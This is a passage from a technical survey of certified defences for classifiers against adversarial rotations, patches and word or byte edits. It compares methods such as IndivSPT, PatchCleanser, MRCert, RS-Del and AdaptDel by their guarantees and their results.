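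The first step is to find where the received value came from. Turning (5, 1) back gives the position

(5 cos θ − sin θ, 5 sin θ + cos θ),

which moves along a short arc as θ changes. Interval arithmetic encloses the arc in a box, with the first coordinate between 4.06 and 4.21 and the second between 2.85 and 3.11. The box is slightly larger than necessary, because the calculation lets the sine and the cosine vary independently.

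The second step is to reverse the interpolation. The received value is a weighted average of four original pixels, one of which is the pixel at (3, 3). If that pixel has weight w, then

p′ = wp + (1 − w)n,

where n is the weighted average of the other three. The defender knows nothing about those three yet, so n could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting n = 1 gives the smallest possible p, and n = 0 gives the largest:

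1 − (1 − p′)/w ≤ p ≤ p′/w.

A smaller weight gives wider limits. To be safe, the defender uses the point in the box that is farthest from (3, 3), where the weight is smallest. The box crosses the line at height 3, so the received value could have come from the group of four pixels above the line or the group below it, and each needs its own calculation:

| Part of the box | Farthest point | Weight w | Lower limit on p |
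|---|---|---|---|
| Above height 3 | (4.21, 3.11) | 0.373 | 0.73 |
| Below height 3 | (4.21, 2.85) | 0.365 | 0.72 |

Both upper limits are above 2, so they add nothing to the fact that no pixel is brighter than 1.

The third step combines the limits on the original pixel. The defender has to keep the weaker lower limit, 0.72, because they don't know which part of the box is the right one. Other received pixels near this position give more limits, and the original pixel has to satisfy all of them, which narrows its value to the interval [0.73, 1].

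This pixel was a favourable case because its received value was close to white. With a weight of 0.373, a received value between about 0.37 and 0.63 would give no information at this stage, because the limits would allow everything from black to white. Handwritten digits are mostly black and white, while photographs contain many values in between, which probably helps explain why the method works much better on digits.

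### Refinement and splitting

After the first pass, the defender has limits for every pixel and can repeat the calculation using those limits instead of the full range from 0 to 1. Suppose the first pass had limited each of the three neighbours in the example to at most 0.9. The neighbours could then contribute less to the received value, so the lower limit on p would rise from 0.73 to about 0.90. Checking only the farthest point is no longer enough, because a larger weight can now give the weaker limit, so the defender has to check all four corners of each part of the box.

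Fischer and colleagues tested refinement on 20 MNIST digits, each rotated by three random angles. The first few repetitions greatly reduced the error bound, and later ones reduced it only slightly more. Each repetition took almost no extra time. They used ten repetitions in the main experiments.

The defender can also split the range of attack angles and compute a separate set of originals for each part. This makes each box smaller and the limits tighter. For some parts, two received pixels imply incompatible limits on the same original pixel, for example at least 0.73 and at most 0.4. No original can satisfy both, so the defender can rule out every angle in that part. This often eliminates much of the range, although the defender never learns the exact angle.

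Once the set of originals is ready, the defender draws a random angle b, rotates x′ by b and the whole set by every remaining total angle a + b, and computes the largest possible distance between the results. They reuse the same set for every draw. In the rotation experiment, Fischer and colleagues fix E at 0.45 and use 500 random angles to bound ρ, the share of angles for which the error might exceed E. If all 500 pass, they can certify that ρ is at most about 1.4%. If 200 rotated copies are then all classified the same way, the certified radius is still 52 degrees, far more than needed for attacks of up to 10 degrees.

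### Results for attacked digits and other data

In the main test of IndivSPT, Fischer and colleagues attacked each of 1,000 MNIST digits three times, with rotations of up to 10 degrees. The smoothed classifier labelled 82% of the attacked pictures correctly, and for 81% they could certify that the label matched that of the original. They do not specify whether the 81% is a share of all attacked pictures or only of the correctly labelled ones, as it was according to the wording of the conference version. If it covers only the correctly labelled ones, the share of all attacked pictures would be about 66%.

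In a test on 100 digits with shifts of up to one pixel on each axis, the classifier was right on 75% of the attacked pictures and certified 59%. Bounding the error took 14 seconds per picture, compared with 0.26 seconds for rotation, because the defender could discard fewer of the possible shifts. Smoothing took another 20 to 25 seconds in both cases.

The circular mask is essential for rotation, even though the corners of MNIST pictures are usually black, because the defender cannot know what left the frame and has to allow any value there. Without the blur, the certification rate fell to 11%.

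On ImageNet, the calculated sets of originals are much too large. They give error bounds of around 40, whereas Fischer and colleagues consider values up to about 2 manageable. With the number of noisy versions they use for ImageNet, covering an error of 40 would require noise of strength 15, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The calculated limits still form a picture that a person can easily recognise, but some pixels remain almost unrestricted, which makes the total bound too large to be useful.

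The size of the inverse set depends on what information the transformation destroys, as a test with recorded speech shows. Changing the volume multiplies the whole signal by a constant, and changes in decibels add up, so rounding to 16 bits is the only source of error unless the signal clips. Fischer and colleagues changed the volume of 100 recordings by up to about one decibel and bounded the error at 0.0055 or less for 92 of them. The bound was far larger for the other eight because amplification had clipped parts of the recordings.

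The guarantee also assumes that the defender knows which interpolation method the attacker used. If the defender assumes the wrong method, the calculated set may not contain the true original. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) tested classifiers on rotated bird photos with three interpolation methods and found that accuracy at the worst angle sometimes differed by more than 15 percentage points between methods. A network trained against attacks with bilinear interpolation was still more vulnerable to rotations that copy the nearest pixel.

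### What the stronger guarantee costs

The MNIST results allow only a rough comparison, because the networks, angle ranges and test images differ.

| Defence | What holds for a received photo | Result on MNIST | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaseSPT | No proof | 99% accurate under attack, ±30° | 1 |
| DistSPTˣ | No individual certificate, only the expected test-set score | 90% certified on clean pictures, ±30° | 74 |
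| DistSPT | Same label as the original, for at least 99% of originals | 85% certified on clean pictures, 91 of 100 on attacked ones, ±30° | 22 |
| IndivSPT | Same label as every possible original | 81% certified on attacked pictures, ±10° | 25 |

For digits, IndivSPT gives the stronger guarantee and takes about as long as DistSPT, since nearly all the work in both is the two-layer vote. With 200 rotated copies and 10,000 noisy versions of each, that vote takes two million runs of the network. The published results for IndivSPT are narrower than those for DistSPT, covering a third of the rotation angle and no colour photographs.

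The loss of accuracy on photographs comes mostly from the noise. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the BaseSPT experiment correctly classifies 91% of unmodified images, while the one trained for DistSPT correctly classifies 56%. On ImageNet, accuracy falls from 76% to 38%. Fischer and colleagues identify noise resistance as the main limit on their methods, and improving it would raise the certified accuracy. For IndivSPT on large photos, however, better noise certificates would not be enough unless the error bound also came down from 40.

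Each of these certificates has a 1% chance of being wrong, ten times what Li and colleagues allow. An operator who certifies thousands of incoming photos would want to lower that chance, which requires more samples or yields fewer certificates.

### Later work on rotation and scaling

Most later methods avoid the problem by starting from the original image, as Cohen and colleagues do with the tool from Airbus and ONERA. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies multi-sensor driving systems against rotations and shifts of a vehicle, and notes that certification usually happens before deployment.

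*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) reports much higher scores by changing where the randomness enters. The method adds the random angle to the attacker's angle first and then interpolates only once, directly from x, so the proof does not need to account for interpolation error. Certified accuracy for rotations of up to 10 degrees is 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on ImageNet, and for scaling by up to 20% it is 90.3% on CIFAR-10. But if an attacker saves the rotated picture as a file, the defender has to interpolate again, and the proof does not cover images interpolated twice. Strictly speaking, the result is therefore not even a forward guarantee for a classifier that receives image files.

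Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't be compared directly with those of Fischer and colleagues, because the two papers assume different attackers. Their comparison also uses the uncorrected figures. It lists 42% for the earlier method on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 6.8 degrees, although the corrected DistSPT score is no higher than 32% even without rotation. Hao and colleagues put DistSPT and IndivSPT in one column of their results, which hides the difference between their guarantees.

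Another approach, used in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, is to rotate every picture to a standard orientation before classifying it. If this worked exactly, x and x′ would become the same picture and the backward guarantee would hold without any random copies. On a pixel grid, interpolation leaves the two standardized pictures slightly different, so a proof would again need to bound that difference.

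Muravev and Petiushko reused the two-layer construction for gamma correction with 8-bit rounding. They describe how to bound the error either from a training set or for each input, but report certified accuracies only for the training-set bound. IndivSPT on MNIST therefore still seems to be the only published demonstration of a backward guarantee that covers every possible original of an image rotated with interpolation.

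There seems to be no such demonstration for scaling. The construction applies in principle, since the logarithms of scaling factors add. But the interpolation error Muravev and Petiushko found was too large for the inner layer. For a shrunken picture, IndivSPT would also have to cover a very large set of possible originals.

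## Patches and text edits

The amount of information a change destroys does not by itself predict how hard it is to get a backward guarantee. A sticker on a stop sign hides whatever was underneath it, yet certifying the received picture against further stickers also covers the original. An email with an extra word still contains every original word, but the original is not covered when the received email is certified against further insertions.

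### A patch can be written back

In a patch attack, the attacker chooses a square of limited size anywhere in the picture and sets its pixels to any values. The attacker can also print the patch and stick it on a real object. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers who know the defence can easily break most methods that try to clean up the picture first, and proposed the first certified defence against patches.

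A 16-by-16-pixel patch covers only 0.5% of a 224-by-224 picture, but it erases 768 values. About 10¹⁸⁵⁰ different contents could have been underneath, so the defender cannot recover the right one. The covering condition still holds because, as with single-pixel overwrites, another patch could write the old values back, so the original is one allowed patch away from x′.

This depends on the attacker being free to choose the patch's contents. If the attacker could only black out a square, the same information would be lost, but adding another black square could not restore it. A certificate against blackouts, computed on the received picture, would therefore not cover the original, as with blur.

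*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) uses the symmetry of patches for a certificate that works after deployment. A second patch in the same place can undo the first, so the original picture is one patch away from the received picture x′. If a defence gives x′ and every picture one patch away from it the same label, it also gives the original that label. The argument assumes that x′ is either clean or carries a single patch of at most the stated size.

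The system labels every pixel, for example to separate road from pavement. It cuts the picture into vertical strips as wide as the patch and makes five partial views, each showing every fifth strip. For each view, one network fills in the hidden strips and another labels the pixels, which gives five votes on each pixel. A patch touches at most two neighbouring strips, so it can change at most two of the five votes. If all five votes on a pixel in the received picture are "road", at least three are also "road" in the original.

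On clean pictures from ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes with 150 classes, 46% of pixels were both correct and certified against a patch covering 0.5% of the picture. But the average overlap between predicted and true regions fell from 53% to 25%, probably because each view shows only a fifth of the picture.

An attacker within the limits cannot forge this certificate but can prevent it by changing a single vote. Voting defences for whole-picture labels often tolerate some disagreement. If a patch touches at most Δ views, it can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2Δ votes, so a lead above 2Δ on the received picture proves that the original has the same label. The original needs a lead above 4Δ to guarantee that the lead stays above 2Δ after an attack. With five views and Δ = 2, a 5–0 vote can become 3–2, which keeps the label, but a lead of one is too small to certify it. With ten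 views and the same Δ, a 10–0 vote can fall only to 8–2, and the lead of six is still above the required four.

### Masking twice

Classifying small pieces of a picture lowers accuracy. PatchCleanser, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, describe in detail, instead hides a small part and classifies the rest. It uses a set of overlapping masks, at least one of which hides the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch 16 pixels wide, for example, vertical masks 32 pixels wide can start 17 pixels apart. The method then works as follows:

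1. Classify the picture under each mask in turn. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each masked version whose label differs from the majority and add every mask to it as a second mask. If all the results for one version agree, return their label.
3. If no version passes, return the majority label from the first step.

The original is certified if it gets the same label under every pair of masks, including pairs that repeat a mask. To see why this is enough, suppose that label is "stop sign" and the attacker adds a sticker. Some mask M hides the sticker completely, so the original and the received picture are identical under M. The received picture therefore gets the label "stop sign" under M, whether alone or with any second mask.

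If all labels agree in the first step, they must be "stop sign". If they disagree and the majority is wrong, the version masked with M is in the minority and passes the second step, which returns "stop sign". A version with a wrong label cannot pass, because adding M as the second mask changes its label to "stop sign". If the majority is right and no version passes the second step, the third step returns "stop sign".

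This is a forward guarantee, so the defender cannot tell whether it applies to a given received picture.

### Why a fooled picture never gets the certificate

A defender could try to run the same check on the received picture. Because the true label is unknown, the check compares every masked version with the base classifier's label f(z) for the unmasked picture z. Writing z_MN for z under masks M and N, the certificate requires

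f(z_MN) = f(z) for all masks M and N.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that no patched picture that fools the base classifier can pass this check if its original did. Let x be the certified original, let f(x′) ≠ f(x), and let M be a mask that hides the patch. Then

f(x′_M) = f(x_M) = f(x) ≠ f(x′).

The certificate for x′ would require f(x′_M) = f(x′), so it fails.

The certificate would be valid if the defender could obtain it, because the original is one patch away from the received picture. But a successful attack always causes disagreement, so the received picture fails the check. With additive noise, a large enough certified radius at the original leaves a sufficient one at the received picture, but no amount of robustness at the original helps with patches. Requiring agreement under three or four masks doesn't help either, because the argument needs only one mask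 that hides the patch.

The proof relies on the comparison with the unmasked picture. *CrossCert*'s form of the condition requires only that the masked versions agree with one another. Under that rule, a fooled picture could pass if every mask, even one far from the sticker, broke the attack. If the attack still worked under at least one mask, the picture would not pass.

### Disagreement as a warning

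Disagreement between masked predictions prevents certification, but it can also reveal an attack. A detection defence returns the base classifier's label and raises a warning if any mask changes it. If all masked versions of the original image agree with its label, every patch that changes the label triggers a warning, because hiding the patch restores the original label. The base classifier keeps its ordinary accuracy, but clean images can also trigger warnings. In Yatsura and colleagues' detection experiments, the system raised false warnings for about 20% of correctly labelled pixels.

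The absence of a warning does not prove that the original image had the same label. If a mask already gave the original a wrong label, an attacker may find a patch that produces this label under all the other masks too, so the predictions agree and no warning appears. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier detection methods failed to certify about one in four ImageNet images, and that attacks on these images usually escaped detection.

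HiCert also takes the classifier's confidence into account. It can certify an original even if the classifier mislabels some masked versions, as long as confidence in those wrong labels is low. It warns about received pictures that have low-confidence masked versions. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture, HiCert reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 to 0.1 percentage points. Fewer originals can then be attacked without a warning, but the guarantee still depends on the unseen original.

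Too many warnings can be a problem, since an attacker could use patches to make a system stop and ask for help. *CrossCert* compares two recovery defences and can give another forward guarantee, that no allowed patch changes the label or triggers a warning. Zhou and colleagues call this *unwavering certification*. It holds if both defences certify the original with the same label, because no patch can then make them disagree. At best, 44.7% of ImageNet pictures and 78.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures were correctly labelled and had this guarantee.

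### A different number of masks for each type of input

MRCert certifies pictures that fool the classifier by no longer comparing every masked version with the unmasked picture. It first tests whether the received picture looks clean or patched, then uses the result to choose the label and the certificate. The first matching row of the table applies.

| What the masks show | Label returned | Condition for a certificate |
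|---|---|---|
| No pair of masks changes the picture's label | The unmasked picture's label | No three masks change it |
| After some mask M, no two further masks change the label | The label under M | After some mask M, no three further masks change the label |
| After some pair of masks, no two further masks change the label | The label under that pair | No certificate |
| None of these | The unmasked picture's label | No certificate |

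Suppose a sticker makes the base classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Hiding the sticker with mask M changes the label, so the first row does not apply. The rest of the test then receives the same input as it would for the original image under M. If three further masks never change the label "stop sign", MRCert returns "stop sign" with a certificate.

The third row is needed even if the attacker can use only one patch. The defender does not know which of the pictures one patch away from x′ is the original, so the certificate has to cover all of them. Some of these differ from the true original by two patches, one that the attacker placed and one that exists only in the proof. The third row gives such pictures the same label.

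An original is *round-trip certified* if no four masks change its label. Every patched version then receives both the right label and a certificate. If a patched version fools the classifier, a mask M that hides the patch makes it identical to the original under M. M and any three further masks make four, so they cannot change the label. This condition is stricter than PatchCleanser's two-mask condition, so fewer originals meet it.

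Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on 500 pictures from each of three datasets, resizing all pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. They attacked the base classifier with full access to it, using 80 random starts of 150 steps each, and kept the worst patched version of each picture. They compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, using the same base classifier for both. ImageNette is a ten-class version of ImageNet. The last column counts only pictures that fooled the base classifier.

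| Dataset and patch width | Base classifier correct | PatchCURE correct | PatchCURE correct and certified | MRCert correct | MRCert correct and certified | MRCert correct and certified, fooled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 pixels | 14.6% | 67.6% | 12.8% | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 0.0% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| ImageNette, 16 pixels | 54.6% | 98.4% | 42.0% | 97.4% | 93.8% | 88.1% |
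| ImageNette, 32 pixels | 0.0% | 98.0% | 0.0% | 95.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 67.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% | 93.0% | 77.4% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 0.8% | 91.0% | 0.2% | 82.4% | 46.8% | 46.6% |

PatchCURE certified none of the fooled pictures, as the theorem implies, but it returned the right label more often than MRCert in every row. An operator who needs only the label would do better with PatchCURE.

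The attack did not target MRCert's own rules, so an attacker who knew them might prevent more certificates. The share of round-trip certified originals gives a lower limit that holds for every attack. On the full ImageNet validation set, this share was 38.7% for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches, compared with 30.5% and 12.1% for a voting defence. The voting defence's ordinary accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 81.3% for MRCert. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, the voting defence did slightly better than MRCert, with 28.6% against 28.2%.

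The extra masks take more computation. With ten masks, there are 55 ways to apply one or two different masks, but 385 ways to apply up to four. Even so, certifying the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. Patch size limits certification more than computation does. Round-trip certification against one patch requires the same agreement that PatchCURE requires against two, and PatchCURE could not certify any picture against two patches of 48 pixels.

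### Inserted words are undone by deletion

Suppose an attacker inserts "meeting" into the text "Claim your free prize", so that a spam filter receives "Claim your free meeting prize". A certificate against further insertions covers texts such as "Claim your free meeting prize today". It does not cover the original, because every text it covers contains the word "meeting".

A filter that accepts every text containing "meeting" and rejects all others would satisfy this certificate for any number of further insertions. It would still have rejected the original as spam. The certificate on the received text is therefore true but does not show how the filter would classify the original.

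For insertions, the inverse set consists of deletions, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note. With at most one inserted word, the defender has to check the received text and the five texts made by removing one word from it, which include "Claim your free prize". For short texts and few insertions, the defender could run the classifier on every candidate. A text of 100 words with at most two insertions has 5,051 possible originals, so checking them all takes about as many runs as smoothing often needs. With up to five insertions, there are about 79 million.

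If an attacker deletes words, the original is the received text plus the missing words. Even a single missing word could be any word in the vocabulary, at any position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a received text of five words has about 300,000 possible originals if one word was deleted.

### Smoothing by random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) smooths a classifier by deleting each word of its input, or each byte of a computer file, with probability p. The smoothed classifier then takes the usual vote over predictions on the shortened inputs. Although the method only deletes, its certificates also cover insertions and replacements.

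The proof compares the parts that two texts have in common. Suppose the attacker inserted r words. A random copy of the received text loses all of them with probability pʳ, and those copies are distributed exactly like the random copies of the original. If class A has the share p_A at the received text, the rivals have 1 − p_A. In the worst case, all the rivals' votes come from copies without the inserted words, so their share at the original is at most (1 − p_A)/pʳ. This is below one half as long as

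r < ln(2(1 − p_A)) / ln p.

If the attacker instead deleted r words, only a share pʳ of the original's random copies lack all of the missing words. A's share at the original is then at least pʳp_A, and the guarantee holds for

r < −ln(2p_A) / ln p.

These are the two radii for Gaussian blur with exponential smoothing, where m = −1/ln p. Deleting words from a text that the defender smooths by deletion is like blurring a picture that the defender smooths by blurring. For replacements, or any mixture of edits, A keeps at least p_A − 1 + pʳ of the votes. The table gives the largest number of edits that a certificate covers when p = 90%.

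| What the attacker did | Computed at the original, p_A = 0.80 | Computed at the received text, p_A = 0.80 | Computed at the original, p_A = 0.99 | Computed at the received text, p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 4 | 8 | 6 | 37 |
| Deleted words | 8 | 4 | 37 | 6 |
| Any mixture, including replacements | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

When the attacker may use all three kinds of edit, the distance between two texts is the same in both directions, so the forward and backward radii are equal. When only one kind is allowed, the direction matters and is easy to get wrong. Huang and colleagues count the edits that turn a neighbouring text into the certified one, so their formula for insertions gives the backward radius. A reader who applied it to a known original would claim protection against 37 inserted words when the proof supports only 6.

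Random deletion with p = 90% irreversibly removes most of the text, but this does not weaken the guarantee because the defender never has to restore the original. The noise only has to make random copies of x and x′ overlap, and deletion does this by reducing different texts to the same shorter one. Masking a patch works the same way, because two images become identical when the mask covers the part where they differ.

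As with blur, an irreversible change by the attacker limits the guarantee, because no random copy of the received text contains the missing words. If the attacker deletes seven words and each random copy drops each word with probability p = 90%, then 52% of the original's random copies contain at least one of the missing words. The classifier could assign all of those copies to another class, so even a unanimous vote on the received text would not prove how the original is classified.

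RS-Del's main test was malware detection, where the input is a program file and an attacker edits bytes to make it look harmless. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, accuracy on one dataset was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. At the same rate, 91% of files were correctly classified and certified against 128 edits. The median radius was 137 bytes, and no file can have a radius above 138 at this rate, so the deletion rate limited most certificates. Raising the rate to 99.9% increased the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%.

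A radius of 137 bytes is a median of 0.06% of a file's length. Even so small a radius can matter, because 83% of the matches found by a widely used set of hand-written malware rules depended on fewer than 128 bytes. The smoothed detector was also harder to fool with four of the six published attacks tested, most of which changed far more than the certified number of bytes.

### A deletion rate that depends on length

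A long review can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be understandable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the deletion rate with length, so that texts of above-average length keep about the same number of words. For film reviews averaging 231 words, it keeps about 23 words, which means deleting 90% of an average review and 97.5% of one with 920 words. AdaptDel+ instead groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group.

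This could break the backward guarantee, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate, so the original may have had a different rate from the received text. Pixel noise that depends on the input has the same problem. AdaptDel's proof accounts for the change in rate. For each possible combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, it computes the length of the neighbouring text and the deletion rate that text would have had, then bounds the vote at that rate. A certificate computed on the received text therefore covers the label that the original would have had.

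The next table compares the two versions with a fixed deletion rate of 90%. The tasks are rating reviews (Yelp), judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB), detecting spam (SpamAssassin) and detecting unreliable news (LUN). The radius is the average number of edits of any kind, counting misclassified texts as zero.

| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate: accuracy | Fixed rate: radius | AdaptDel: accuracy | AdaptDel: radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy | AdaptDel+: radius |
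|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 58.6% | 0.75 | 57.0% | 0.99 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2.35 | 88.0% | 2.86 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.8% | 5.03 | 97.7% | 6.25 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2% | 98.2% | 4.94 | 97.9% | 5.65 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubles the average radius on spam and news but adds little to it on the two review datasets. For spam, the median number of texts covered by a certificate rises from about 10³⁹ to 10⁷³. These counts are less impressive than they look, because each additional edit a certificate allows multiplies the count by millions.

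Certifying a text takes 5,000 runs of the network, or about two to four seconds on a data-centre graphics card. AdaptDel is often faster than the fixed-rate method because the network processes fewer words. The certificates have a 5% chance of being wrong, compared with 0.1% in most of the image experiments.

These radii come from clean texts, and an attack can reduce them. With a fixed deletion rate of 90% and 99% agreement, a clean text has a radius of six edits. After two edits, the received text still has at least 80% agreement and a radius of three, which covers the attack. After three edits, the guaranteed radius is only two, so the defender may not be able to certify the label.

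Edit distance also ignores meaning. "I loved it" and "I hated it" differ by one word replacement, so a classifier with a certificate for one edit must give both the same label and be wrong about one of them. If it certifies "I loved it" as positive, the backward guarantee is that it would also have labeled "I hated it" positive.
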